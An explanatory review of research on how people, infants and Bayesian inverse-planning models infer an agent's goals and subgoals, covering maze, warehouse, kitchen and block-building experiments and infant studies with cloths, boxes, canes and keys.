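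| Wall | The alien's trips | Did they share the square? | Did people infer a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Direct, given the wall | Yes | No |
| Yes | Indirect | Yes | Yes, most strongly |
| No | Direct | No | No |
| No | Indirect | Yes | Yes |

In both the first and last rows, the alien started from the same places and passed through the same square. People expected it to return to the square from elsewhere when there was no wall, but not when a wall made the square part of the route to the destination. So people were not just counting visits to the square, because counting would have led them to the same prediction in both cases.

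People were also more confident when the detour was larger. They inferred a far stop more strongly than a near one, and they were most confident when the alien started on the other side of the wall and had to go furthest out of its way. Repetition also increased their confidence. The social psychologist Fritz Heider had long before named this cue "equifinality", the same result reached by varying means.

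M3 captured all of this, with a correlation of 0.96. M1 predicted the direct route whatever the alien had done before, so its correlation was essentially zero. M2 and H could learn that the alien sometimes headed for the square and sometimes for the destination, but not that the square came first.

Participants saw a route through the crucial square from the first trial, so they never had to think of that square themselves, whereas M3 evaluated all 136 squares. This made the task easier for people than for the model. It can't explain why participants rejected the stop when there was a wall, because the same routes were on offer with and without the wall. But it does mean that the experiment tested whether people can recognise a suggested stop, which is easier than finding one.

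M2 best predicted people's judgments in the first two experiments, and M3 did in the third. Baker and colleagues explain this difference by suggesting that people also infer the kind of goal, by considering which kind best explains all the paths they have seen. To test this, they calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths in each experiment. In all three, the model that best explained the paths also best predicted people's judgments.

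The model that explained the paths best also predicted people's judgments best, but the other models did not rank the same way on both measures. In the first experiment, H explained the paths worst of the four models, slightly worse than M1, but predicted people's judgments second best. In the second, M3 explained the paths far better than H but predicted people's judgments far worse. People may choose a kind of goal only roughly by how well it explains the paths, or they may choose it for some other reason that happened to favour the best-explaining model all three times.

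### A detour is not a means

M3 detects a stop by the distance it adds to the route. If the only shortest route to the destination runs through a particular square, an agent who wants to visit that square will take the same path as one who only wants to reach the destination. With $\kappa$ at 0.6, the odds against a stop there are about 91 to 1 before the first trip and don't change even after the thousandth.

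(If there are two equally short routes and the agent always takes the one through the square, a little evidence does build up. Each trip is then half as likely without a stop as with one, and the seventh trip tips the balance.)

This limits M3's use for finding instrumental steps, because many of the clearest ones lie on the shortest route. A person has to open a closed cupboard to take a cup from it, so under M3, even watching someone do this every morning would provide no evidence that the open door was a subgoal.

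The opposite difficulty is that M3 can find a subgoal that is not a means to the goal it infers. Like the man's stop at the postbox, a woman's stop at the market on the way home does not help her get there. She may have enjoyed looking round, or she may have needed onions for a dinner that isn't on the observer's map. She may even have left the house only for the onions, and gone home because the errand was done. M3 treats the market as the subgoal and home as the "final goal" in all of these cases, because it uses only the order in which she reached them.

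The wording of both papers reflects this ambiguity. In 2009, Baker and colleagues illustrated subgoals with errands such as dropping off a letter. In the earlier paper, they had called the spot in the mouse's box a "desired means" to the cheese. But the mouse could have reached the cheese sooner by skipping that spot, so if it wanted to pass through there, the cheese alone doesn't explain why.

A detour can reveal a stop that really is a means to the goal, but only when the observer's map is incomplete. Suppose a woman walks past her locked front door to collect her key from a neighbour's house, then comes back and goes in. An observer who doesn't know the door was locked will see an unnecessary detour and infer a stop at the neighbour's. Once the observer learns about the lock, the shortest route into her house includes the neighbour's, so the detour is no longer evidence of a separate subgoal.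 Under M3, the evidence for a subgoal is therefore strongest when the observer can't see how the stop helps the agent reach the destination.

### Beyond small mazes and MIT students

The three 2009 experiments involved 55 people, all from one university's volunteer pool. Baker and colleagues compared the models with average ratings, which a model can match closely without describing how any one participant reasoned. The participants also had a good deal of help, since they knew that the aliens were intelligent and couldn't walk through walls, and in the first two experiments they could see all the likely goals.

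Baker and colleagues offer a partial defence, arguing that navigating a maze has much in common with more natural tasks, and that the same mathematics extends to agents who lack information or interact with one another. But they admit it is "not yet clear" whether their findings explain how people understand actions outside the laboratory. They suggest that moving around obstacles may even be an unusually favourable case, since people may have evolved to do it, and to judge others doing it, nearly as well as possible.

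The results also don't settle how people arrive at their judgments. Baker considers two other mechanisms that would produce similar answers in these mazes. People might have learned from long experience how others tend to move, or they might imagine themselves in the agent's place and see what they would do. He thinks unfamiliar situations could distinguish the three mechanisms. In those situations, someone relying on experience should become unsure, while someone imagining their own choices should expect others to make the same mistakes they would. He cites evidence that people expect others to be more rational than they are, which counts against the second mechanism.

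Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) later extended the approach to behaviour with several subgoals in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added what the agent can see and what it believes in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) lists further studies in which inverse planning predicted people's inferences about groups, emotions and agents who make mistakes. These studies make it less likely that the original results apply only to a few mazes, though most address questions other than where an agent means to stop.

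There can also be too many possible goals to check. In a room of 136 squares, there are about 18,500 ways to pair one stop with one destination, and about 2.5 million with a second stop. Baker's programs checked every possibility, which he expected to be impossible in realistic settings. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes that people think of a few goals based on what they see and test only those. For example, someone who watches a person stack the letter block "i" on top of "n" and "k" may think of the word "pink". If the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p", the observer can use inverse planning to see that "pink" is now a poor guess. If so, people may miss a stop because they never thought of it.

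The figures in all these mazes were also dots, without bodies. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) point out in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* that a wheelchair user's best route depends on their body as well as the map. This matters for M3 because an observer who assumes that everyone can climb steps will infer that a wheelchair user who travels to a distant ramp wanted to visit the ramp.

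Shah and colleagues built a model that represents arms, legs, blocks and gravity, and compared its answers with those of 60 people who judged how someone would build a structure out of blocks. The model matched people's answers closely, and did better than rules of thumb based on the distance between blocks. In some trials, participants saw the finished structure and had to say which first move was more likely, such as lifting one red block and letting the blocks on top of it fall into place. M3 could never have identified that move as a subgoal, because it lies on the efficient route. But participants could judge it as a step towards the structure only because they already knew what the builder was trying to make.

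## How the parts of a longer plan are inferred

In the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues allowed an agent at most one stop before its destination, but ordinary errands often involve several. An office worker who goes out at lunchtime may need stamps and a sandwich on Mondays and only a prescription on Fridays. Someone watching from the window doesn't know what the stops are, how many there are, or whether every trip has the same purpose.

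Nakahashi and colleagues extended the subgoal model to cases like this. They set the problem in a warehouse with nine items in three rows and three delivery points. Each job has one destination and one or more item lists, each naming one to three items, with at most one from each row. For every delivery, a scheduler picks one of the job's lists. Workers may also pick up extra items, but only if this adds no steps to their route. An observer sees the routes and has to work out the lists.

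### Sorting trips into lists

The first ingredient is the probability of a path given one list. It extends the formula for a single stop by giving the path one leg for each place on the list. For a list $g_1,\dots,g_M$ with the destination in last place,

$$P(\text{path}\mid g_1,\dots,g_M)=\prod_{m=1}^{M}\;\prod_{t\in\text{leg }m}P(a_t\mid s_t,g_m).$$

A path that misses a stop, or makes the stops in the wrong order, has a probability of zero.

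The second ingredient is a prior for how trips share lists. Nakahashi and colleagues used a Dirichlet process, which doesn't fix the number of lists in advance. The more trips already use a list, the more likely another trip is to use it, but there is always some chance that a trip uses a new one. The parameter $\alpha$, which they set to 0.015, controls that chance. At this value, the probability that eight trips drew on more than one list is only about 4% before any paths are observed.

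There are 4,140 ways to sort eight paths into groups, and each group could have any of 63 lists. The model therefore samples explanations instead of checking them all:

1. Give every path its own list, chosen at random but favouring lists that explain the path well.
2. Take each path in turn and reassign it. The chance that it joins an existing list is proportional to the number of other paths using that list times the probability of the path given the list. The chance that it starts a new list is proportional to $\alpha$ times the path's average probability over all possible lists.
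3. For each list in use, draw its contents again in light of all the paths now assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, counting how often each list turns up.

This procedure is called Gibbs sampling. A list that keeps turning up is one that the model considers probable.

### Evidence from a route that costs nothing extra

A detour to an item is strong evidence that the item is on the list, for the same reasons as in the mazes. But some of the warehouse jobs involved no detours, because the worker could collect everything on the list along a shortest route. The only clue in those jobs was that the worker kept passing the same items.

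A simplified warehouse shows how useful such a clue is. Every route passes exactly one item in each row, and all 27 combinations are equally short. A worker passes items 2, 5 and 8. Based on this trip alone, the most likely list contains all three items, with a probability of 43%, because a worker with that list would have to pass exactly those items. The probability that the list contains only item 2 is about 5%.

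Now suppose the worker makes more trips that have only item 2 in common. If each trip had its own unrelated list, the worker would pass item 2 one time in three. If item 2 were the whole list every time, the worker would always pass it. Each trip therefore triples the odds that all the trips share this list. The odds start at 63 to 1 against, because it is only one of 63 possible lists. They turn in its favour on the fourth trip and reach about 104 to 1 after eight, even though the worker has never taken an extra step.

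If four of the trips pass item 1, the other four pass item 3, and the trips in each set have nothing else in common, the paths are only about 1.7 times as likely under two lists as under eight separate ones. Any further support for two lists has to come from the prior, which strongly favours few lists.

Nakahashi and colleagues tested the full model on 29 adults in the United States, who first learned the rules by doing a warehouse job. For each of 22 other jobs, they saw eight paths and said how many lists the job had and what was on them. The researchers compared the predictions of four models with the share of participants who chose each list.

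| Model | How it infers lists | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Lets trips share lists | 0.973 |
| Independent | Interprets each path separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | Takes the list that best fits each path as certain | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Counts the share of paths that would satisfy a list | 0.267 |

In one job, every path detoured to item 5 but also passed other items. People and the full model inferred that the list contained only item 5, while the other models added lists that weren't needed to explain the evidence. In another job, every path was an efficient route to the destination, but people and the full model still inferred the two correct lists, one with only item 1 and the other with only item 3.

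Unlike someone at an office window, the participants knew that every job had a list, that only nine items could be on it, and that workers picked up extras when this took no more effort. Nakahashi and colleagues also point out that the Dirichlet process makes a list likely because other trips have used it, whereas a real agent would prefer the more efficient of two ways to do a job.

The model represents the items as required parts of a job. A worker earns the reward at the destination only after collecting everything on the list, but no item makes the destination easier to reach. If anything, people would ordinarily say that the worker goes to the destination to deliver the items. The model cannot represent what the items are for, so it would treat a spare machine part and a birthday cake the same way.

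People may also fall short of this kind of inference when there are many ways to reach a goal. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, describe a robot that must collect three parts to assemble a key for an orange or a green door. Suppose the robot takes a route that would suit the orange key but isn't the shortest way to collect the orange parts. Ordinary inverse planning then favours the green door, while people often say orange because they haven't noticed the shorter route.

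In Nakahashi and Yamada's experiment, 47 adults in Japan watched an agent collect parts and judged which of four products it was making. A model that favours easily predicted plans correlated with the judgments at 0.916, against 0.765 for full inverse planning. Full inverse planning did worse the more kinds of part the agent still had to collect. The researchers designed the tasks so that the two models would disagree, so the gap may be smaller in everyday cases. Full inverse planning fitted a minority of participants better.

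### Desires built from "and", "or" and "then"

A shopping list is a simple kind of goal. People can also want either of two things, or want one thing only after another. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) describes such wants with a small grammar that joins simple goals with "and", "or" and "then". The grammar can make expressions of any length, and the prior gives shorter ones higher probability.

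They also separate a desire from an intention, which is a particular sequence of goals that would satisfy the desire. For example, someone may want either coffee and milk or just tea, followed by a scone. Three intentions would satisfy this desire: tea then scone, coffee then milk then scone, or milk then coffee then scone. The agent usually picks the one that requires the least effort and carries it out efficiently. To infer the desire, the observer adds up the probability of the observed actions over all the intentions that could satisfy it.

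When someone visits A and then C, repeated trips can help an observer tell whether they wanted "A then C" or "A and C" in either order. If both orders are equally easy, a person who wants "A and C" will go to A first only half the time, while a person who wants "A then C" always will. One trip therefore favours the ordered desire by 2 to 1, and an identical trip the next day raises this to 4 to 1. In the experiment, people also believed more strongly that the order mattered after seeing the same trip twice.

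Thirty-three people saw 19 pictures of an agent's movements over one or two days and rated three possible desires for each. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a version that used only the length of each desire and whether the actions satisfied it. However, participants rated only the three desires the model ranked highest, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have thought of a different one.

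In the grammar, "then" records only the order of a plan's parts. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues' examples include a man who goes to a grocery store and then to his kitchen to make breakfast, and a man who wants to exercise and then bathe. The grammar would write both as "A then B", even though the shopping is a means to the breakfast and the exercise is not a means to the bath.

"Or" is more informative. If someone who usually has coffee is just as happy with tea when the coffee runs out, an observer has in effect run the swap test and learned that the person wants something both drinks provide. But the grammar records only "coffee or tea", not whether the person wants to quench their thirst, warm up or leave their desk.

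Later work uses computer programs to represent a wider range of goals. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) represents games that people invented for themselves as programs that award points. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a system for teaching robots from a few demonstrations, infers programs that can include subgoals, physical constraints and rules about the order of the subgoals. But an observer who has inferred a program that lists subgoals in order still can't tell which of them the person would want even if they led to nothing else.

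### Agents who plan a little way ahead

The models described so far assume that an agent knows the whole route to each stop and makes mistakes only in individual steps. But people often start with an incomplete plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it reaches a limit on how much it can search, acts on the most promising partial plan it has found, and then searches again.

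In their method, sequential inverse plan search, the observer keeps a collection of guesses about such an agent's goal, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan. When the agent acts, the observer extends any plan that has run out, gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action, and drops the poor ones. Now and then the observer proposes a new goal or replans from the point where a guess went wrong. The observer therefore doesn't have to compute a complete plan for every goal in advance.

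In one test, an agent moves through a maze to reach one of three gems. Doors block the way, and each key opens only one door. In one case the agent wants the blue gem and uses its only key on the nearest door on the way there, when it should have collected two other keys first. It can no longer reach the blue gem, but the method still infers that this was its goal.

Eight people judged ten such routes in a pilot study, and the method's inferences correlated with their average judgments at 0.89. The correlation for ordinary inverse planning was 0.51, even with advance access to the routes. In one route that shows why, an agent picks up a key that suggests it wants the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue one. People switch their guess to blue, but the ordinary model still favors yellow because it treats turning back as a run of random errors. Eight people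 is a small sample, but the method also did well on routes that five other people produced, ranking the right gem first 79% of the time after three quarters of the route.

This model represents one step as a means to another. Its description of the maze includes what each action requires and what it changes, so a plan includes a key because the key opens a door, and it includes the door because the door leads to a gem. The observer can therefore recognize the key as a means even when it lies on the shortest route, which wasn't possible in the model with a single stop.

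However, the observer assumes that the key is only a means rather than inferring it, because the three gems are the only candidate goals. It can't recognize someone who collects keys and would have taken this one anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the assumption that goals are final as a limitation.

Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model of blocks and bodies. The builder's goal is always a finished arrangement of blocks, and each movement matters only for the energy it takes and whether it helps produce that arrangement. In the block-building experiment, the model's output correlated with the 60 participants' answers at 0.88. In a second experiment, people judged whether a builder would use one hand or two, and the correlation was 0.93. Participants never had to decide whether a builder also cared about an intermediate arrangement.

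An observer may need to consider the social downsides of an action as well as the limits of the agent's body. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) found that people consider downsides that depend on the relationship between the people involved, along with physical effort and the value of the goal. A man who takes the long way to the kitchen may only be avoiding a colleague he has quarrelled with.

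### Recipes and their parts

A cook might describe what she is doing as chopping an onion, making soup or preparing dinner. Researchers in automated planning represent these levels of description with a hierarchical task network, which lists ways to break each large task into smaller ones until only single actions remain. Making soup, for example, might break down into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking.

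In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) used such networks to build a Bayesian model of observed behaviour. In this model, the agent first chooses how to break its task down, favouring ways that take less effort, and then puts the resulting actions in any order that works. The observer sees some of these actions but doesn't know how far through the plan the agent has got.

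There are too many possible plans to add up, so for each goal the observer compares the best plan that fits the observed actions with the best plan for that goal overall. A goal loses support if the actions fit only a roundabout way of achieving it. For example, if someone takes a step that belongs only in an elaborate version of carbonara, the observer should consider a different dish whose ordinary recipe includes that step.

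The main test used simulated kitchens with more than 1,000 possible meals. After 40% of the actions, the method ranked the right meal first 44% of the time, against 33% for an earlier method that returns only the most efficient explanation. After 80% of the actions, the earlier method did better, at 92% to 80%. The simulated cooks always chose the most efficient plan, which suited the earlier method. The test involved no human behaviour or judgments, so these results don't show how well the method would do with real cooks.

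Zhang and colleagues also show that an unrelated action can mislead a method that has to explain every action. When they added one step, pouring milk into a second pot, to a record of someone making spaghetti carbonara, the earlier method inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the added step was instead putting spaghetti into a third pot, the method found no explanation at all. They prove that their own framework would keep carbonara as a possibility in such cases if it had a planner that allows for unrelated actions, but they had no such planner to run.

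An onlooker would say that the cook is chopping the onion to make soup, and the links in a task network come closest to expressing this. But a network uses the same link for other relations. In the kitchen test, a three-course meal breaks down into a starter, a main course and a dessert, just as a soup breaks down into its steps. Plenty of people would eat a dessert without a main course, but few would chop an onion if there were to be no soup. The network represents both the dessert and the chopping as parts of a larger task because a programmer wrote it that way.

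### Subgoals that save thinking

Some subgoals serve only to make planning easier, like the cathedral on the visitor's way across the city. In a similar example from *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022), someone goes from work to the post office by way of a familiar café because the route from there is easier to work out.

In their model, an agent travelling from $s$ to a subgoal $z$ pays for the length of its path $\pi$ and also for the time $t$ it spends searching for that path:

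$$R(s,z)=\sum_{\pi,t}P(\pi,t\mid s,z)\,\bigl[-|\pi|-t\bigr].$$

The agent picks the subgoals that give the best total over all legs, averaged over the trips it might need to make. Which subgoals help depends on how the agent searches. Splitting a route at its midpoint saves effort for an agent that searches outwards, because two short searches cover less ground than one long one. It doesn't help an agent that wanders at random.

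To test this, the researchers had 806 people learn their way around small networks of eight places and then say where they would stop on the way from one place to another. The theory based on how much search planning requires predicted their answers better than the other theories of why people choose subgoals. A simple rule predicted them even better: pick the places that lie on the greatest number of shortest paths between other places. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like this rule to approximate the full calculation.

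This makes subgoals harder for an observer to infer, because people can pass through such places with little or no detour. Correa and colleagues looked at cases where a participant took one of several equally short paths between two points and later named a subgoal for the same trip. The path agreed with the named subgoal 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% if participants had picked among the shortest paths at random. If these figures held for every trip, an observer would need to see about 35 trips that agreed with a suspected subgoal to reach odds of ten to one in its favor. The true link between paths and subgoals may be stronger, since participants named their subgoals some minutes after making the trips and may have planned differently by then.

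In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) had people write down their plans, because plans are hard to infer from movements. Participants programmed a robot to walk around a grid and switch on lights, and they could save a sequence of instructions as a subroutine to reuse. They favoured short programs and programs with few actions, but they also reused subroutines more than either preference would predict.

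In one of the study's examples, a program needs 18 instructions if the programmer writes out every action, but only 13 with a subroutine that the program uses three times. The robot moves the same way in both cases, so someone watching it couldn't tell which program it was running. Finding the subroutine wouldn't reveal the programmer's goal either, because the subroutine makes the robot walk forward three times and then switch on a light, and only the light counts towards the task.

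## When infants see a means as a means

The adults who judged warehouse workers and block builders learned the rules beforehand, then rated goals or picked items from a list. Babies can't do any of this, so to find out whether a baby thinks someone opened a box just to open it or to get the toy inside, psychologists have to rely on how long the baby looks at things and what it reaches for.

Their main method is habituation. An infant watches the same short event repeatedly while an observer times how long the infant looks. As the infant gets bored, its looking time falls. Typically, once it has fallen to half its starting level, the researchers show new events that differ from the original in different ways. If infants look longer at one of these than at another, the researchers infer that it departs further from how the infants had understood the original.

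*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes a 1998 experiment in which the psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method to study reaching. An infant sees a person reach for one of two objects, for example a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right, and then the objects swap places. Infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer when the person reached to the same side and got the ball than when she reached to the other side and got the bear. Her movement changed more when she reached for the bear, so the infants seem to have been tracking the object rather than the movement.

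Infants also seem to need to see the person pass up another object. If the bear is the only object on the stage during habituation, they don't look longer when the person later reaches for something else. Inverse planning would predict this, because someone who would be happy with any toy will also reach for the only one there.

But a direct reach can't show whether infants understand means. The person immediately touches the thing she wants, so there is no earlier object that an infant could mistake for her goal. The infants may also have linked her with the bear without thinking that she reached in order to get it.

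### Lids, cloths and canes

In *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Interpret Action in Context* (Woodward and Sommerville, 2000), infants watched someone touch the lid of a box and then grasp the toy inside. The touch alone is ambiguous, because the person may be interested in the box or in something it contains. After seeing the whole sequence, the infants treated the touch as directed at the toy, even when they later saw the touch by itself. In another experiment, where the touch still came before the grasp but did not help make it possible, the infants did not connect the two.

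*Shifting goals* (Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2005 experiment in which Sommerville and Woodward studied a similar sequence with a cloth. A woman sits behind two cloths, each with a toy at the far end. She pulls one cloth towards her until its toy is within reach, then takes the toy. She repeats this until the infant loses interest. So far, her actions don't show whether she wants that cloth or that toy. Then the toys change places. She now grasps either the same cloth, which holds the other toy, or the other cloth, which holds the first toy, and stops without pulling.

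Twelve-month-olds looked longer when she grasped the old cloth with the new toy on it. They apparently expected her to grasp whichever cloth held the toy she had been getting. Ten-month-olds as a group did not look reliably longer at either event.

Sommerville and Woodward also showed some 12-month-olds a version in which the toy sat next to the cloth instead of on it. The woman still grasped the cloth, pulled it and then took the toy, but pulling the cloth didn't bring the toy closer. These infants did not think she was reaching for the cloth to get the toy.

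This comparison is more informative than the main result. If infants had only learned that pulling a cloth comes before getting a toy, they should have responded the same way in both versions. They responded differently, so they seem to have cared whether pulling the cloth helped to get the toy.

An inverse planner would make the same distinction. Pulling the cloth is the only way to get the toy when it is out of reach on the cloth, but a detour when the toy is beside it. Suppose the detour wastes one unit of effort and $\beta$ is 1. A woman who wanted only the toy would then pull the cloth first on about 27% of trials, and the chance of her doing so nine times in a row would be about seven in a million. If she does, a better explanation is that she also has a goal involving the cloth.

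Among the 10-month-olds, those who were better at pulling cloths to get toys paid more attention to which toy the woman was after, and those who were worse paid more attention to which cloth she used. Using a means may help infants understand it, or some 10-month-olds may just be ahead of others in both using and understanding means.

To find out which, Sommerville and two colleagues taught infants to use an unfamiliar tool. According to the University of Washington's *Psychologists show experience may be the best teacher for infants* (2008), 10-month-olds rarely use a cane spontaneously. The researchers divided 51 of them into three groups. One practised pulling toys in with a cane, one watched an adult do it, and one did neither. All the infants then saw a researcher use a cane to get a toy. In the test, they saw either the same cane around a new toy or a new cane around the same toy.

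Only the infants who had practised looked longer at the new toy, and the effect was clearest in those who had become best at using the cane. Sommerville suggested that performing an action well requires infants to anticipate what comes next, and that they then apply the same skill when they watch someone else.

### Which rabbit helped the bear?

In four experiments published in 2023, the psychologists Brandon Woo and Elizabeth Spelke tested whether young children use their understanding of means and ends to judge who is being helpful. Children watched a puppet show with two closed boxes, each containing a different toy. In six opening scenes, a bear tried and failed to open one particular box. One of two rabbits then helped the bear lift the lid, and the bear grasped the toy inside. The rabbits took turns, so both helped equally often.

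A pair of hands then swapped the toys. In the closing scenes, one rabbit opened the box the bear had struggled with, which now held the wrong toy. The other rabbit opened the box the bear had ignored, which now held the toy the bear had been getting. Woo and Spelke call the first rabbit the Means-Helper and the second the End-Helper. The show stopped as soon as a box was open, so the children never saw how the bear reacted. An experimenter who didn't know what a child had seen then held out both rabbits and asked, "Who do you like?"

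Twenty-one of 24 children aged 15 months reached for the End-Helper, while 20 of 24 infants aged 8 months reached for the Means-Helper. Neither age group had looked longer at one rabbit's action than at the other's, so the children weren't just choosing whichever rabbit had been more interesting to watch.

The 15-month-olds' choice is hard to explain unless they understood that the bear had wanted the toy. The 8-month-olds may have thought that the bear wanted the box open. But they may also have preferred the Means-Helper because it repeated the bear's action on the same box, since infants sometimes prefer puppets that imitate others. Woo and Spelke ran three more experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

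In the second experiment, another group of 24 8-month-old infants saw the bear take a toy directly from a box that was already open. A hand then moved the toy out of the box. The infants looked for 9.9 seconds on average when the bear jumped into the empty box, and for 7.5 seconds when it went to the toy. So 8-month-olds can tell that a toy is the goal and its box isn't, at least when the bear goes straight for the toy.

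The third experiment began with the same direct grasps, but then the hands swapped the toys and closed the boxes, and the rabbits acted as they had in the first experiment. The 8-month-olds preferred the End-Helper. If they simply favoured a rabbit for acting on the bear's usual box, they should have preferred the Means-Helper again. In the fourth experiment, each rabbit left the stage after opening its box without touching the toy. Children of both ages still preferred the End-Helper, so they probably did not think that rabbit wanted the toy for itself.

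| Experiment | Children | How the bear first got the toy | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 aged 15 months | From a closed box, with help | 21 reached for the End-Helper |
| 1 | 24 aged 8 months | From a closed box, with help | 20 reached for the Means-Helper |
| 3 | 16 aged 8 months | Directly from an open box | 58% of looking went to the End-Helper |
| 4 | 24 aged 15 months | From a closed box, with help | 56% of looking went to the End-Helper |
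| 4 | 24 aged 8 months | Directly from an open box | 57% of looking went to the End-Helper |

(The pandemic forced Woo and Spelke to run the last three experiments over Zoom, which is why they measured looking at the rabbits instead of reaching for them.)

These results rule out a general preference for imitators, but they are less decisive about the 8-month-olds in the first experiment. In the later experiments, infants of that age could work out what the bear wanted, and they favoured the rabbit that provided it. In the first, they might not have worked out any goal and might instead have preferred the rabbit that acted most like the bear. Woo and Spelke conclude that the infants chose the Means-Helper "at least in part" because they took the box to be the bear's goal. Woo and Spelke did not repeat that condition, so the claim that 8-month-olds favour a helper who provides only the means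 rests on one group of 24 infants. Their method also depends on young children preferring helpers, which other researchers have not always found.

Even so, their interpretation changes how we should read some earlier work. In a 2011 study, infants of 5 and 9 months preferred a puppet that helped another puppet open a box with a toy in it to one that pushed the lid down. Infants would make this choice whether they understood that the struggling puppet wanted the toy or thought it just wanted the box open, so the result doesn't show that they understood its plan. As long as the toy stays in the box, an observer that mistakes the means for the end, whether infant or machine, will still pick out the same puppet as the helper.

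### A key that nobody needs

Swapping the toys works like the swap test for a means, because the toy can now be reached through a different cloth or box. None of these experiments included the skip test, which measures whether infants expect an agent to leave out a step that has become unnecessary.

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of six tasks that use short animations of simple shapes to test both infants and computer programs, includes such a test. In one task, a shape repeatedly fetches a key, uses it to remove a barrier around an object, and then goes to the object. Later, the barrier no longer blocks the way, and the shape either goes straight to the object or fetches the key first. An observer who understands what the key was for should be more surprised when the shape fetches the key.

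In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the task to 48 infants aged 11 months. The infants looked about equally long at both endings ($F(1,47)=0.03$, $p=.853$). If infants in general had no expectation about the key, about 85% of such experiments would find a difference at least this large.

We can't put this down to the animations being too abstract, or to infants losing interest over Zoom. In another of the tasks, infants from the same group saw a shape go around an obstacle to reach an object. When the shape took the same roundabout path after the obstacle had gone, they looked longer than when it went straight there. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) reports a similar result with 24 infants aged 12 months, who looked longer when a character made a detour although another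 character had just cleared its path. (In the same study, infants of that age gave no sign of thinking that a helper aims to make things easier for the character it helps.)

Infants around their first birthday expect an agent to drop an unnecessary detour, but the 11-month-olds didn't show the same expectation about an unnecessary tool. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that they may not have understood what the key did or what the shape's final goal was. In earlier studies, infants had succeeded with means they already knew, such as cloths, or with tools they had practised using. The 11-month-olds had no chance to try the key. Stojnić and colleagues propose making its effect more obvious in future versions, for example by having objects change colour on contact.

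That explanation is plausible, because infants can see an obstacle disappear but have to learn that this particular shape removes barriers. But they did see the shape remove a barrier in eight videos before the test. The null result could also be due to the scene's layout, which changed between the first videos and the test. Stojnić and colleagues suspect that such changes confused infants in some of the other tasks. So 11-month-olds may still be able to understand a tool as a means, but the experiment shows that any such understanding doesn't extend easily to a new tool they have only watched on a screen.

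In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) tested a Bayesian model on the benchmark. The model uses the same softmax rule as other inverse planning models, but it also learns about each agent from one video to the next. It starts with no assumption about which object the agent prefers and only a weak assumption that the agent is efficient. With each video, it updates its estimates of the agent's preferred object and $\beta$. It then rates an ending as less plausible if the ending requires a large change in its estimate of the goal or of $\beta$, or if the agent's movements are hard to explain at all.

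This makes an unneeded key surprising under the model. A shape that has always taken the most efficient route now takes a less efficient one, so the model has to lower its estimate of $\beta$. Each program's score is how often it rated the expected ending as more plausible than the unexpected one, so guessing would give 50%. The Bayesian model scored 98.5% on the key task, while three neural networks trained on the benchmark's training videos scored between 67% and 80%.

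The networks' scores are less impressive than they look. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes three versions of the test: one with no barrier, one with a barrier that isn't in the way, and one with a barrier that blocks the object.

| Version of the test | Bayesian model | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 98.8% | 98.8% to 99.7% |
| A barrier that isn't in the way | 97.0% | 55.2% to 78.2% |
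| A barrier that blocks the object | 99.7% | 47.1% to 62.9% |

The networks did very well only when there was no barrier at all. Stojnić and colleagues tested the same kinds of networks. They conclude that the networks did not understand what the key was for, because an observer who did would also know that a misplaced barrier makes no difference. These were small networks from several years ago, and the results don't apply to today's far larger models.

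The Bayesian model had a different advantage, because it was given the exact position of everything in the scene and, like the 2020 model of the maze with keys and gems, a description of what a key does. Working out what the key does may have been the hard part for the infants. The model's success shows that an observer who knows how a tool works can use ordinary inverse planning to judge when an agent needs it, but the model doesn't explain how anyone learns how the tool works.

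### Do infants have to do it themselves first?

The cane study suggests that infants learn what a tool is for by using it. To test this, researchers have to decide when an infant is using something as a means, which isn't always obvious. An infant who pulls a cloth because it likes the cloth will also get the toy lying on it.

*The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* (Fagard, Rat-Fischer and O'Regan, 2014) shows how misleading such successes can be. The study followed five infants from 12 months until each could use a cardboard rake to get an out-of-reach toy. When the toy lay against the inside of the rake, some infants succeeded at around 12 months, but Fagard and colleagues counted these successes as ambiguous because any pull on the rake would have brought the toy along. When there was a gap between the rake and the toy, infants of that age mostly reached for the toy, played with the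 rake, or touched the toy with the rake without trying to bring it closer. They began to use the rake deliberately only between 16 and 20 months, and fairly suddenly.

Five infants are too few to fix an age, and the rake task with a gap is harder than the cloth task. But the study is a good reason not to assume that infants who get a toy by pulling a cloth understand the cloth as a means. Researchers have to judge this from the infant's movements, much as infants in the experiments have to judge whether a cloth is a means or an end for someone else. In the cloth studies, researchers count a pull as planful only if the infant keeps looking at the toy, pulls in one continuous movement, and then takes or touches the toy within three seconds.

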